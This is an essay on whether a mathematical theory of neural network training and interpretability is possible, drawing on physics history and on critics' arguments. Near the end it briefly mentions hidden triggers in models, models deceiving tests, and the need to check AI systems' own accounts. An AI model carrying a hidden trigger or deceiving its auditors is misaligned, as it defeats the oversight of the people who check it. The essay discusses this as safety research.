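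The comparison with conservation laws is exact. In physics, Noether's theorem says that a continuous symmetry of a system usually comes with a quantity that stays constant. The two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by ab, has such a symmetry, because doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. During training with very small steps, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, where s is the correct multiplier, so a² − b² stays constant. Suppose s is 4. If both weights start equal and close to zero, the difference is 0 and training ends at a = 2 and b = 2. If a starts at 3.87 and b at 0, the difference is about 15 and training ends near a = 4 and b = 1. The conservation law determines which of the many perfect solutions the network reaches. Simon and colleagues report similar laws for ReLU networks and for attention, though training on random batches breaks them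 slightly, in predictable ways.

In other, looser comparisons, gradients are like the fields that transmit forces, solvable networks are like the hydrogen atom, and infinite networks are like an ideal gas. Others are historical. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and trial and error in building aeroplanes helped to motivate aerodynamics, which later explained how birds fly.

### Carnot's limit

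Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. He concluded that the maximum depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else. In its later form, the greatest possible efficiency is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150 °C (423 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), this is 1 − 303/423, or 28%. Engines of Carnot's day managed a few per cent.

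Carnot believed that heat was caloric, a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, and that it drove an engine by falling from hot to cold, as water drives a mill. He was wrong, because an engine turns some of the heat into work. His limit on the efficiency of engines survived because the argument for it hardly depends on caloric.

Suppose an ideal engine takes 100 joules of heat from the boiler and delivers 28 joules of work. An ideal engine is reversible, so 28 joules of work can also drive it backwards and return 100 joules of heat to the boiler. A better engine that delivered 35 joules of work from the same heat could drive the ideal one backwards and have 7 joules left over, with the boiler unchanged. Those 7 joules would come from the condenser, which would receive 65 joules from the better engine and lose 72 to the reversed one. This is impossible, because no engine can run on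 the heat of its surroundings alone. Carnot also concluded that it was impossible, but he thought that the condenser would be unchanged too and the 7 joules would come from nothing. In the second half of the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann derived much of thermodynamics from the statistics of molecules, while some scientists still doubted that molecules existed.

Carnot's limit is good evidence that a general law can hold even if its discoverer is wrong about the underlying mechanism. But it only sets a maximum efficiency and doesn't predict how a particular engine will perform. Averages are also likely to be less useful for networks than for gases. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so random variation changes its averages by less than one part in 10¹¹. For 10,000 independent neurons, the figure would be about 1%. The neurons of a trained network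 are not independent, and training has given them different roles that an average doesn't capture.

### Balmer's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885, Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found a formula for the four visible lines that Anders Ångström had measured:

λ = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres

For n = 3, this gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.2 nanometres, which is the red line.

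| n | Balmer's formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

Balmer had designed the formula to fit these lines, so a line he hadn't used was a better test. For n = 7 the formula gives 396.97 nm, where Balmer knew of no line. A colleague told him that astronomers had already measured one there, along with others in the ultraviolet, and the formula fitted them all closely.

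Nobody could explain the formula until Niels Bohr did in 1913, 28 years later. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only the energies −13.6/n² electronvolts, and that it emits light when it drops from one to another. A drop from n = 3 to n = 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to light of 656 nanometres. Bohr also derived the constant to within about 6% from the values then available for the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant. His model failed for atoms with more than one electron, and quantum mechanics replaced it in the 1920s.

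Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with many laws that people found by measurement and explained later, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. So far, scaling laws are a weak match for Balmer's formula. His constant is the same for all hydrogen, whereas researchers have to fit new scaling-law constants for each training recipe, and quite different constants can fit the same runs. The closest thing to Bohr's derivation of Balmer's constant is Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation of the data exponent from the statistics of a text, but it covers only one of the scaling-law constants.

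### Turbulence

Carnot and Balmer did not know the underlying physics. For fluids, people do. Claude-Louis Navier published the equations of motion in 1822, and George Stokes gave them a firmer basis in 1845. They apply Newton's second law to every small piece of the fluid. If the density is constant, they are

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f

together with the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density, μ the viscosity and f any outside force. Most of the difficulty comes from the term u·∇u, in which the velocity acts on itself.

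In 1883, Osborne Reynolds injected dye into water flowing through glass pipes. In slow water the dye formed a straight thread, and in fast water it broke up and mixed. He found that the change depends on a single quantity, now called the Reynolds number:

Re = ρvD/μ

where v is the average speed and D the width of the pipe. Flow in ordinary pipes is smooth below about 2,000 and usually turbulent above about 4,000. For water in a pipe one centimetre wide, Re is about 1,000 at 10 centimetres per second and 10,000 at a metre per second. Simon and colleagues compare this with the theory of hyperparameters, which likewise helps people foresee the effect of a change without solving the equations. The stability threshold of gradient descent has the same form, since it depends only on the learning rate times the curvature.

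There is also a law for the turbulence itself. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and these into smaller ones still, until viscosity turns the motion into heat. In 1941, Andrey Kolmogorov assumed that at intermediate sizes the energy E(k) depends only on the wavenumber k, which is roughly one divided by the size of the eddy, and on the rate ε at which energy passes down. The units then settle the formula. E(k) is in m³/s², ε in m²/s³ and k in 1/m. Only ε^(2/3) has the right power of seconds, and it must be multiplied by k^(−5/3) to get the right power of metres:

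E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

At a tenth of the eddy size, E(k) is therefore about 46 times smaller. Measurements in wind tunnels and the sea agree closely and put C at about 1.5, although some finer statistics deviate from the theory.

None of this predicts where the next eddy will be. That requires simulating the flow, and the number of grid points needed grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. A Reynolds number of 10,000 takes about a billion points, and 100,000 takes about 180 times as many. Simulating the flow around a whole airliner this way would take too much computation, so engineers compute the large-scale flow and approximate the rest with formulas that contain fitted constants. Small errors also grow quickly in a turbulent flow, so even a perfect simulation would eventually get the positions of individual eddies wrong unless it started from perfect measurements.

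### The prize problem is a separate question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can break down within a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that it can break down. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) specifies that the result is for a fluid with an outside force, a case the official problem includes.

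OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean version proves the theorem but found that it differs from the written proof, which therefore still needs peer review. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed to have shown a breakdown without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside their team had yet confirmed that the code states the right problem, and that some of the numerical evidence had not been released. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled and announces no award.

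Settling the question either way will not make turbulence predictable. A proof of breakdown needs only one specially constructed flow, and a proof of smoothness would show that a solution exists without showing what it looks like. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster expects a deeper understanding of the equations to provide new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. But other mathematicians interviewed in the article had so far learned little from OpenAI's proof.

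### Which case is closest to neural networks

Physicists have usually discovered a special case before the general law. For example, they had Newton's second law centuries before special relativity, which reduces to it if the speed of light is infinite. A researcher who commented online on the paper by Simon and colleagues observed that deep learning reverses this order. Theorists already have the general law, which is the training rule, and are now looking for informative special cases. The researcher found this encouraging, because the job would be much harder if theorists had to guess the rule from noisy measurements of how the weights change.

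Fluid dynamics is a reason to temper that optimism, since its researchers have been in the same position since 1845. Of the three cases, turbulence is the most similar to neural networks. In both, people know the equations, many parts interact nonlinearly, and the main successes are thresholds, scaling rules and averages.

If the analogy with turbulence holds, theorists will find good laws for a network's aggregate behavior but none for its individual mechanisms. They could forecast the loss, choose the learning rate and perhaps predict the order in which a network learns broad skills. Anyone who wanted to know which circuits a particular model contains, or whether it has a hidden trigger, would have to train the model and inspect it. Aircraft designers can accept a similar limit because they need only the total lift and drag, which are averages over many eddies, but a safety auditor often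 needs to know about a single mechanism. This outcome would satisfy many engineers, but it would fall well short of a comprehensive theory, and mechanistic interpretability would have to supply the rest by observation.

Networks may be more predictable than turbulent flows. Training ends with fixed weights, whereas a turbulent flow keeps changing, and separate training runs on modular addition often learn the same kind of wave. Even turbulent flows contain recurring structures that follow laws of their own. Wind blowing past a wire sheds eddies from alternate sides at a frequency of about 0.2v/D, where v is the wind speed and D is the wire's diameter. For a wire two millimetres thick in a wind of 10 metres per second, this is about 1,000 times per second, which is why wires hum. We can predict the pitch without being able to predict the rest of the air's motion. Wave features and induction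 heads may be structures of this kind.

In another respect, networks are harder, because a few numbers describe the set-up of a pipe, but the set-up of a language model includes its training text. Kolmogorov's exponent is −5/3 in both air and water, whereas the data exponents Cagnetta and colleagues derived differ between short stories and Wikipedia articles. Any equivalent of Kolmogorov's law for language models is more likely to be a rule for calculating an exponent from statistics of the data than a single exponent for all data.

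### What precedents can prove

People who argue from the history of physics mostly remember the successes. Every law on the list that Simon and colleagues give turned out to have a deeper explanation, and they had no comparable list of regularities that led nowhere. One of those is the Titius–Bode law of the 1770s, which gives the planets' distances from the Sun as

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ

in units of the Earth's distance. It gives 1.0 for the Earth (k = 1) and 5.2 for Jupiter (k = 4), both correct. It then passed two real tests. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at a distance of 19.2, where the formula gives 19.6 for k = 6. In 1801, Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.8, exactly where the formula had a gap at k = 3. An astronomer of the time could reasonably have expected an explanation to follow. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1 and the formula gives 38.8. Many astronomers now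 consider the pattern a coincidence.

Explanatory theories can fail in the same way. In 1867, William Thomson proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, with different knots for different elements. The idea was mathematically rich, and physicists worked on it for about two decades before giving it up.

Carnot's limit shows that a sound general theory doesn't require a correct account of the parts, and Balmer's formula shows that an unexplained regularity need not be an accident. But we can't estimate from these two examples how likely a theory of neural networks is, because nobody has counted how many similar hopes came to nothing.

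History is even less useful for predicting how long a theory will take. Carnot's limit came 112 years after Newcomen's engine and Bohr's model 28 years after Balmer's formula, and turbulence still lacks a full theory more than 180 years after Stokes. Simon and colleagues note that major sciences have usually needed at least several decades, but they expect learning mechanics to solve their ten open problems within a decade. The precedents are equally compatible with that forecast and with a wait of a century. Neural network researchers can also run more experiments in an afternoon than Reynolds could in a year, so even a reliable average of past delays might not apply to them.

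## Arguments that a comprehensive theory is impossible or not worth seeking

Historical precedents don't settle how likely a theory is, so critics base their arguments on the nature of neural networks and of the research on them. Some think a comprehensive theory is impossible because trained networks are too complicated or training is too erratic. Others think a theory may be possible but would be useless or come too late. Most of these arguments are stronger against a full description of one trained network than against a theory of what training typically produces.

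### Decades without success

The simplest argument comes from the record:

1. Competent researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades.
2. If there were a theory to find, they would have found it.
3. They have not found one.

There is probably no comprehensive mathematical theory of neural networks. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, describes pessimism about theory among the people who build AI systems, most academic researchers and all but a few independent safety groups. The critic who wrote it thinks toy models of superposition have been more productive than deep learning theory.

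The weakest premise is that researchers would have succeeded by now. Suppose someone thinks a theory has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 20% chance of being found in a decade of serious work. The chance that it exists drops only to 44% after one failed decade, but to 17% after seven, counted from the learning machines of the 1950s.

Simon and colleagues in effect argue for the shorter count, because deep learning has worked well only recently. Some of the phenomena a theory should explain, such as the similarity between different networks' representations, appeared only in the last few years of scaling. The field has also grown and attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, who can now test ideas quickly by experiment. The LessWrong review agrees that the success is recent and adds that total effort has been small compared with other sciences.

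This reply explains the failure without giving a reason to expect success. A theorist could have said much the same in 2016, and the critic points out that the theory of that time was also sophisticated and turned out to be even less relevant than today's. The case for optimism has to rest on results, such as the correct prediction of where a network's sharpness settles. (Some critics conclude that the missing theory is one of data, but predicting what a network learns takes a theory of the learner as well.)

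### Too much information to summarise

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast a network's recipe with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Their argument is roughly this:

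1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network that does well in a complicated domain contains a great deal of information about that domain, most of which has no shorter form.
3. Any description short enough to grasp would therefore leave out most of what makes the network work.

They conclude that it may be impossible to understand such a network after training. Their examples come from games and everyday knowledge. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. People have long written instruction books for Go without finding a short list of rules that captures strong play. Most of what people know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, doesn't follow from any principle.

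Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They add that compression loses the unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs.

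The weakest point of both arguments is their assumption that understanding a network requires a description that could replace it. People can understand how a library works without knowing what is in the books. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, makes this reply in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He expects part of a language model to be a store of facts, which researchers could treat like a hard disk while they study what determines when the model looks something up. The kilobyte limit is also too strict, since a cell biology textbook has over a thousand pages and its readers still understand something about cells.

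Bushnaq goes further and argues that the rest of the network must be compressible. A function with more adjustable numbers than training examples can fit those examples in countless ways, and most of those fits fail on new inputs. If such a network generalises, he says, the algorithm it runs must have a shorter description than its weights. Segerie objects that a chess program may have memorised many of its heuristics, as players memorise endgames. Bushnaq accepts that memorisation could explain play in stored positions, but not good play in unfamiliar ones.

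His argument shows that a shorter description exists, but that description could still be very long. A description of GPT-3 with a hundredth of its 175 billion parameters would fill more than a thousand thick books. GPT-3 was also trained on more tokens than it has parameters, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to it.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to a comprehensive theory, as Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest. They think the architecture, loss and learning rule fit into small equations that people can understand, and that knowing these is far more useful for changing a system than knowing its weights. They advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns instead of how it works once it has learned. A theory of training takes the data as an input, so it doesn't have to compress them. It could predict how a network stores facts and how often a fact must appear before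 the network learns it, but someone would still have to search the data to find out what the network knows about balloons.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that the brain has a simple summary like the temperature of a gas, because each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The neurons of a trained network also differ from one another, which is a good reason to doubt a theory that averages over neurons. But the objection does not apply to the loss, which is an average over examples.

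### Computation without shortcuts

A theory should predict a result with less computation than producing that result takes. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its result substantially faster than running the process step by step. If the training and behaviour of neural networks are irreducible, a comprehensive theory is impossible.

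Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the last. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the row after 1,024 steps has two black cells, one 1,024 places to each side of the starting cell, and one can prove this without computing the rows in between. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it or proved that none exists.

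Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), describes machine learning as fundamentally connected to irreducibility. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the interaction between a future AI system with general abilities and its surroundings is plausibly irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict the system's behaviour would be to run it in exactly those surroundings. Studying its internal details would then be unlikely to give reliable predictions.

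A system that is irreducible as a whole can still be predictable in part. Wolfram himself writes, in a passage quoted in *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024), that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and that scientists usually study these. The essay on interpretability likewise allows that coarse models could make robust predictions of limited scope.

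Shortcuts are known for some networks. Wu and colleagues can estimate the average output of wide random networks faster than by running inputs through them, and a formula gives the course of training in a two-layer linear network. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, goes further and concludes that the complexity of networks "is not irreducible" because many architectures learn similar functions. That is too strong, since networks could agree in their broad behaviour and still have no shortcut for the details. The similarity does suggest that some properties don't depend on most of the details, and a theory should start with those.

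### Sensitive training runs

Another argument is that small causes have large effects in training:

1. A tiny change in the set-up can change the result of training completely.
2. If so, nobody can predict the result without repeating the whole computation in full precision.
3. A theory has to predict results without doing that.

If all three are true, there can be no theory of training. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) gives striking evidence for the first premise. Sohl-Dickstein trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights on random data. He gave the two layers separate learning rates and tested a fine grid of combinations, keeping everything else the same, including the starting weights. The boundary between the combinations where training converged and those where it diverged was a fractal, a shape that shows new detail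 however far one zooms in. The detail continued over more than ten powers of ten. For a single linear neuron trained on the input 2, by contrast, the boundary is one number, a learning rate of 0.2.

He found fractals in all six versions of the experiment, which included a network with ReLUs, one with no nonlinear function, training on small batches, and training on a single example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) extended the experiment to a 95,973-parameter transformer trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. The boundary had a dimension between about 1.5 and 2 (a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2). This is one preprint about one small model, and its definition of convergence includes thresholds that Torkamandi chose.

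The fractal structure has limited implications because it is at the boundary. Torkamandi also found a region where training converges reliably, and an engineer who stays well inside it doesn't need to know the shape of its edge. Sohl-Dickstein notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal either. If the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the second layer trains, and a known formula describes how it does so. But he adds that the best learning rates are usually close to the boundary, so theorists can't ignore it.

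Training can be sensitive away from the boundary too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both further on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, judged partly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. The effect faded quickly as training progressed, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones. Unlike in textbook chaos, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

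The premise that fails is that an unpredictable path makes everything about the result unpredictable. A single parameter x is enough to show this. Take the loss

L(x) = (4/3)x³ − (3/2)x²

and a learning rate of 1. The gradient is 4x² − 3x, so each step replaces x with

x − (4x² − 3x) = 4x(1 − x)

The loss has a minimum at 0.75, where its curvature is 3. This is above the stability threshold of 2, so from almost any start between 0 and 1, x never settles. A small difference between two runs doubles on average at each step, so runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3000001 are unrelated after about 25 steps. But for almost every start, the long-run average of x is exactly 0.5, and x is below 0.1 in about 20% of steps. A short calculation gives both figures without simulating any run.

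Averages in real training can be even more regular. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the loss curves of transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, each trained for roughly the most compute-efficient time for its size. They subtracted the estimated loss that no model could avoid, then divided each curve by its final value and measured time as a fraction of the run. The rescaled curves were nearly identical across sizes. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the differences between these curves were smaller, for up to the last half of the run, than the differences in unrescaled loss between random seeds at a single size.

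For a constant learning rate, they can derive this from a scaling law. Suppose the avoidable loss is t^(−a) + p^(−b), where t is the number of training tokens and p the number of parameters. The most efficient training length keeps the first term at a fixed multiple r of the second. After a fraction x of the run, the avoidable loss divided by its final value is then

(r x^(−a) + 1)/(r + 1)

and the size of the model has cancelled out. With r = 1 and a = 0.5, every model has 1.5 times its final avoidable loss a quarter of the way through. The curves stopped matching when Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate badly, so the regularity depends on a sensible set-up. It is also a law about the shape of a curve. Each curve is divided by the final loss of its own run, which removes some of the randomness, and the shape alone doesn't predict that final loss.

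Sensitivity to the random seed is a bigger obstacle when no actual network performs near the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that for some abilities, performance across seeds forms two separate groups. If half of all runs score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%, but no network scores close to that. A theory could still predict the share of runs in each group and how it changes with scale, and the paper finds that sudden improvements come from gradual changes in this distribution. But finding out which group a particular network belongs to would require testing it.

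### Undecidable and hard questions

Some critics appeal to the theory of computation. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Networks are programs, and a comprehensive theory would determine what they do, so such a theory seems impossible.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed, finite network, because its proof depends on programs that may run forever, and a network performs the same finite number of operations for every input. Running the digit classifier on every possible image would answer any question about its outputs, although there are too many images for any computer to finish.

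A better method for a ReLU network is to check each pattern of on and off neurons separately, because the network is linear and easy to analyse within a given pattern. With 32 hidden neurons, each either on or off, there are at most about 4.3 billion patterns, which a computer could check at a thousand per second in about 50 days.

Rice's theorem applies to an idealised language model that can read from and write to an unlimited memory, because such a system could carry out any computation. But the theorem rules out only a general method that works for all programs. People have proved many particular programs correct, usually ones written with a proof in mind.

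Results about hardness are more relevant, because they concern finite networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and others proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can produce an output outside given limits for some input in a given region. A small construction shows why verification is hard. For inputs a, b and c that are each 0 or 1,

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One can turn each condition of a logic puzzle into a neuron like this, writing 1 − a where the condition says "not a", and add up the results. The output is then the number of conditions that the input satisfies. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the output equal to the total number of conditions, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

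Katz and others proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can verify every property of every network. Someone could deliberately make a network hard to verify by encoding a hard problem in it. Training doesn't normally do this, so the result doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and others also verified properties of networks with 300 ReLU neurons that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions.

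Training has a similar history. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that finding weights that fit the training data is NP-complete even for a network with three neurons. Engineers can now train networks with billions of parameters because the worst cases behind this result are not the ones they meet in practice.

Proofs of hardness are weak evidence against a comprehensive theory, because they concern the worst case and the theory only has to predict what training typically produces. Hardness is a bigger problem for a theory of interpretability, because an auditor has to check one particular network, and searching for its circuits is also hard in the worst case. Such a theory would have to identify what makes trained networks easier to search than the worst case.

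### Little practical use

*Quick Paper Review* doubts that a theory would be worth much, even if one exists. It argues that theory has mostly explained what people already knew, that engineers could have found even µP by experiment, and that a field that has produced so little is a poor investment. It also reports that deep learning engineers said the academic theory had not helped them with language models.

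Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts of deep learning are already useful, even though no one can explain a whole language model. Besides µP, they list scaling laws, methods that trace a model's output to its training examples, and theoretically motivated optimisers such as Muon. They also argue that applied work benefits from knowing a field's basic objects, just as doctors can use X-rays because physicists studied electromagnetism.

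Parts of this list overstate theory's contribution. Researchers found scaling laws by measurement, and Simon and colleagues name Muon among the optimisers whose advantage in training language models remains unexplained. A theoretical idea can suggest a good method without explaining why it works, but such a method is weak evidence for the theory. Simon and colleagues also advise newcomers to set benchmarks aside and pursue understanding for its own sake, so the lack of practical results is partly a choice.

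The critic's last step, concluding from a poor record that the research is a poor investment, is the weakest. Bushnaq said in 2023 that interpretability was "basically of no practical use for anything" but considered this normal for a new science, since early quantum mechanics was not useful either. However, many theories that start out useless never become useful, so this comparison shows only that a poor record doesn't settle whether the research is worth the investment.

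A theory could also be valuable where people need explanations of trained models, but this need is a more direct argument for interpretability than for a theory of training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions legal settings in which decisions must be explainable, and scientific models that make accurate predictions about proteins but teach biologists little.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

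In 2025, interpretability researchers also disagreed about whether full understanding of a network was a useful goal. In March, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Later that year, Neel Nanda, whose group had made this decision, and his co-authors proposed a more pragmatic approach. Researchers would choose problems that matter for safety and judge methods by measurable progress on them, without first aiming for complete understanding. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal of full understanding and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

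Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than the pragmatists and would cut resources for mechanistic work. They review a decade of methods and say that none has held up over time. Saliency maps, for instance, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that determined a network's answer, but they hardly changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to different kinds on another data set. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working instead with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can amplify or suppress without knowing the mechanism.

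Some interpretability results have lasted, contrary to the charge that none have. Bushnaq, who thinks most published interpretability research is very bad, accepts the explanation of the network that adds modulo 113. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the number of success stories is rising fast, although researchers in the field are used to scepticism and dismissal. The failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe are also an argument for a theory of interpretability, because each method looked convincing until someone thought of the right test, and a theory would specify the necessary tests beforehand.

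The pragmatic position depends on whether methods that work on current models will still work on later ones. Bushnaq doubts that tests based on correlations and outward behaviour will detect deception in much more capable systems, and would rather know how the relevant circuits work. If he is right, someone has to pursue the ambitious goal even though it will take longer to produce useful results. But a laboratory that releases a model this year can't wait for those results, and a tested intervention is better than none. Neither camp's position depends on whether a theory can predict the outcome of training.

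### AI systems as theorists

The last objection is about timing and has two versions. The first is that AI systems will soon do theoretical research better than people, so there is little point in people starting now. The second is that powerful AI will arrive within years, while a theory will take decades and so come too late to make that AI safe.

AI systems can already produce serious mathematics, such as OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, although the written version still needs peer review. They have also begun to interpret networks by translating the Breakout network into program code, but that network was designed rather than trained, which makes it easier to interpret.

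AI systems' mathematical ability doesn't automatically carry over to developing a theory of neural networks. The Navier–Stokes problem was stated precisely before any AI system worked on it. Nobody has yet precisely defined a feature, or what it means for two networks to learn the same thing, so part of the task is to find the right questions. AI systems may become good at that too.

Simon and colleagues give three replies. They think theory is already useful and will have an effect soon. They expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI systems rather than from AI systems alone. They also argue that people will have to oversee AI systems, which is easier with a theory people can understand. The LessWrong review calls these replies their weakest response to critics, mainly because its author doubts that current theory is useful. The second reply is a forecast, and the pace of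 AI progress makes it uncertain. The third is the most robust because it would hold even if AI systems did all the research. People would still need some way to check an AI system's account of how AI systems work.

The version about lateness assumes that research will continue at its past speed, so the two versions undermine each other. A theory may not take decades if AI systems become excellent theorists, and human theorists are still needed if they don't. Both versions can be right only if AI systems become dangerous before they become good at this kind of research, or if they are good at it but people can't trust what they produce.

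People could check some parts of an AI-written theory without trusting its source, by recording its predictions and then training new networks. A few dozen runs could confirm or refute predictions about the loss or the order of learning. But to check a claim that a particular model misbehaves on fewer than one in a billion inputs, people would need a proof they could verify or an explanation they could follow.
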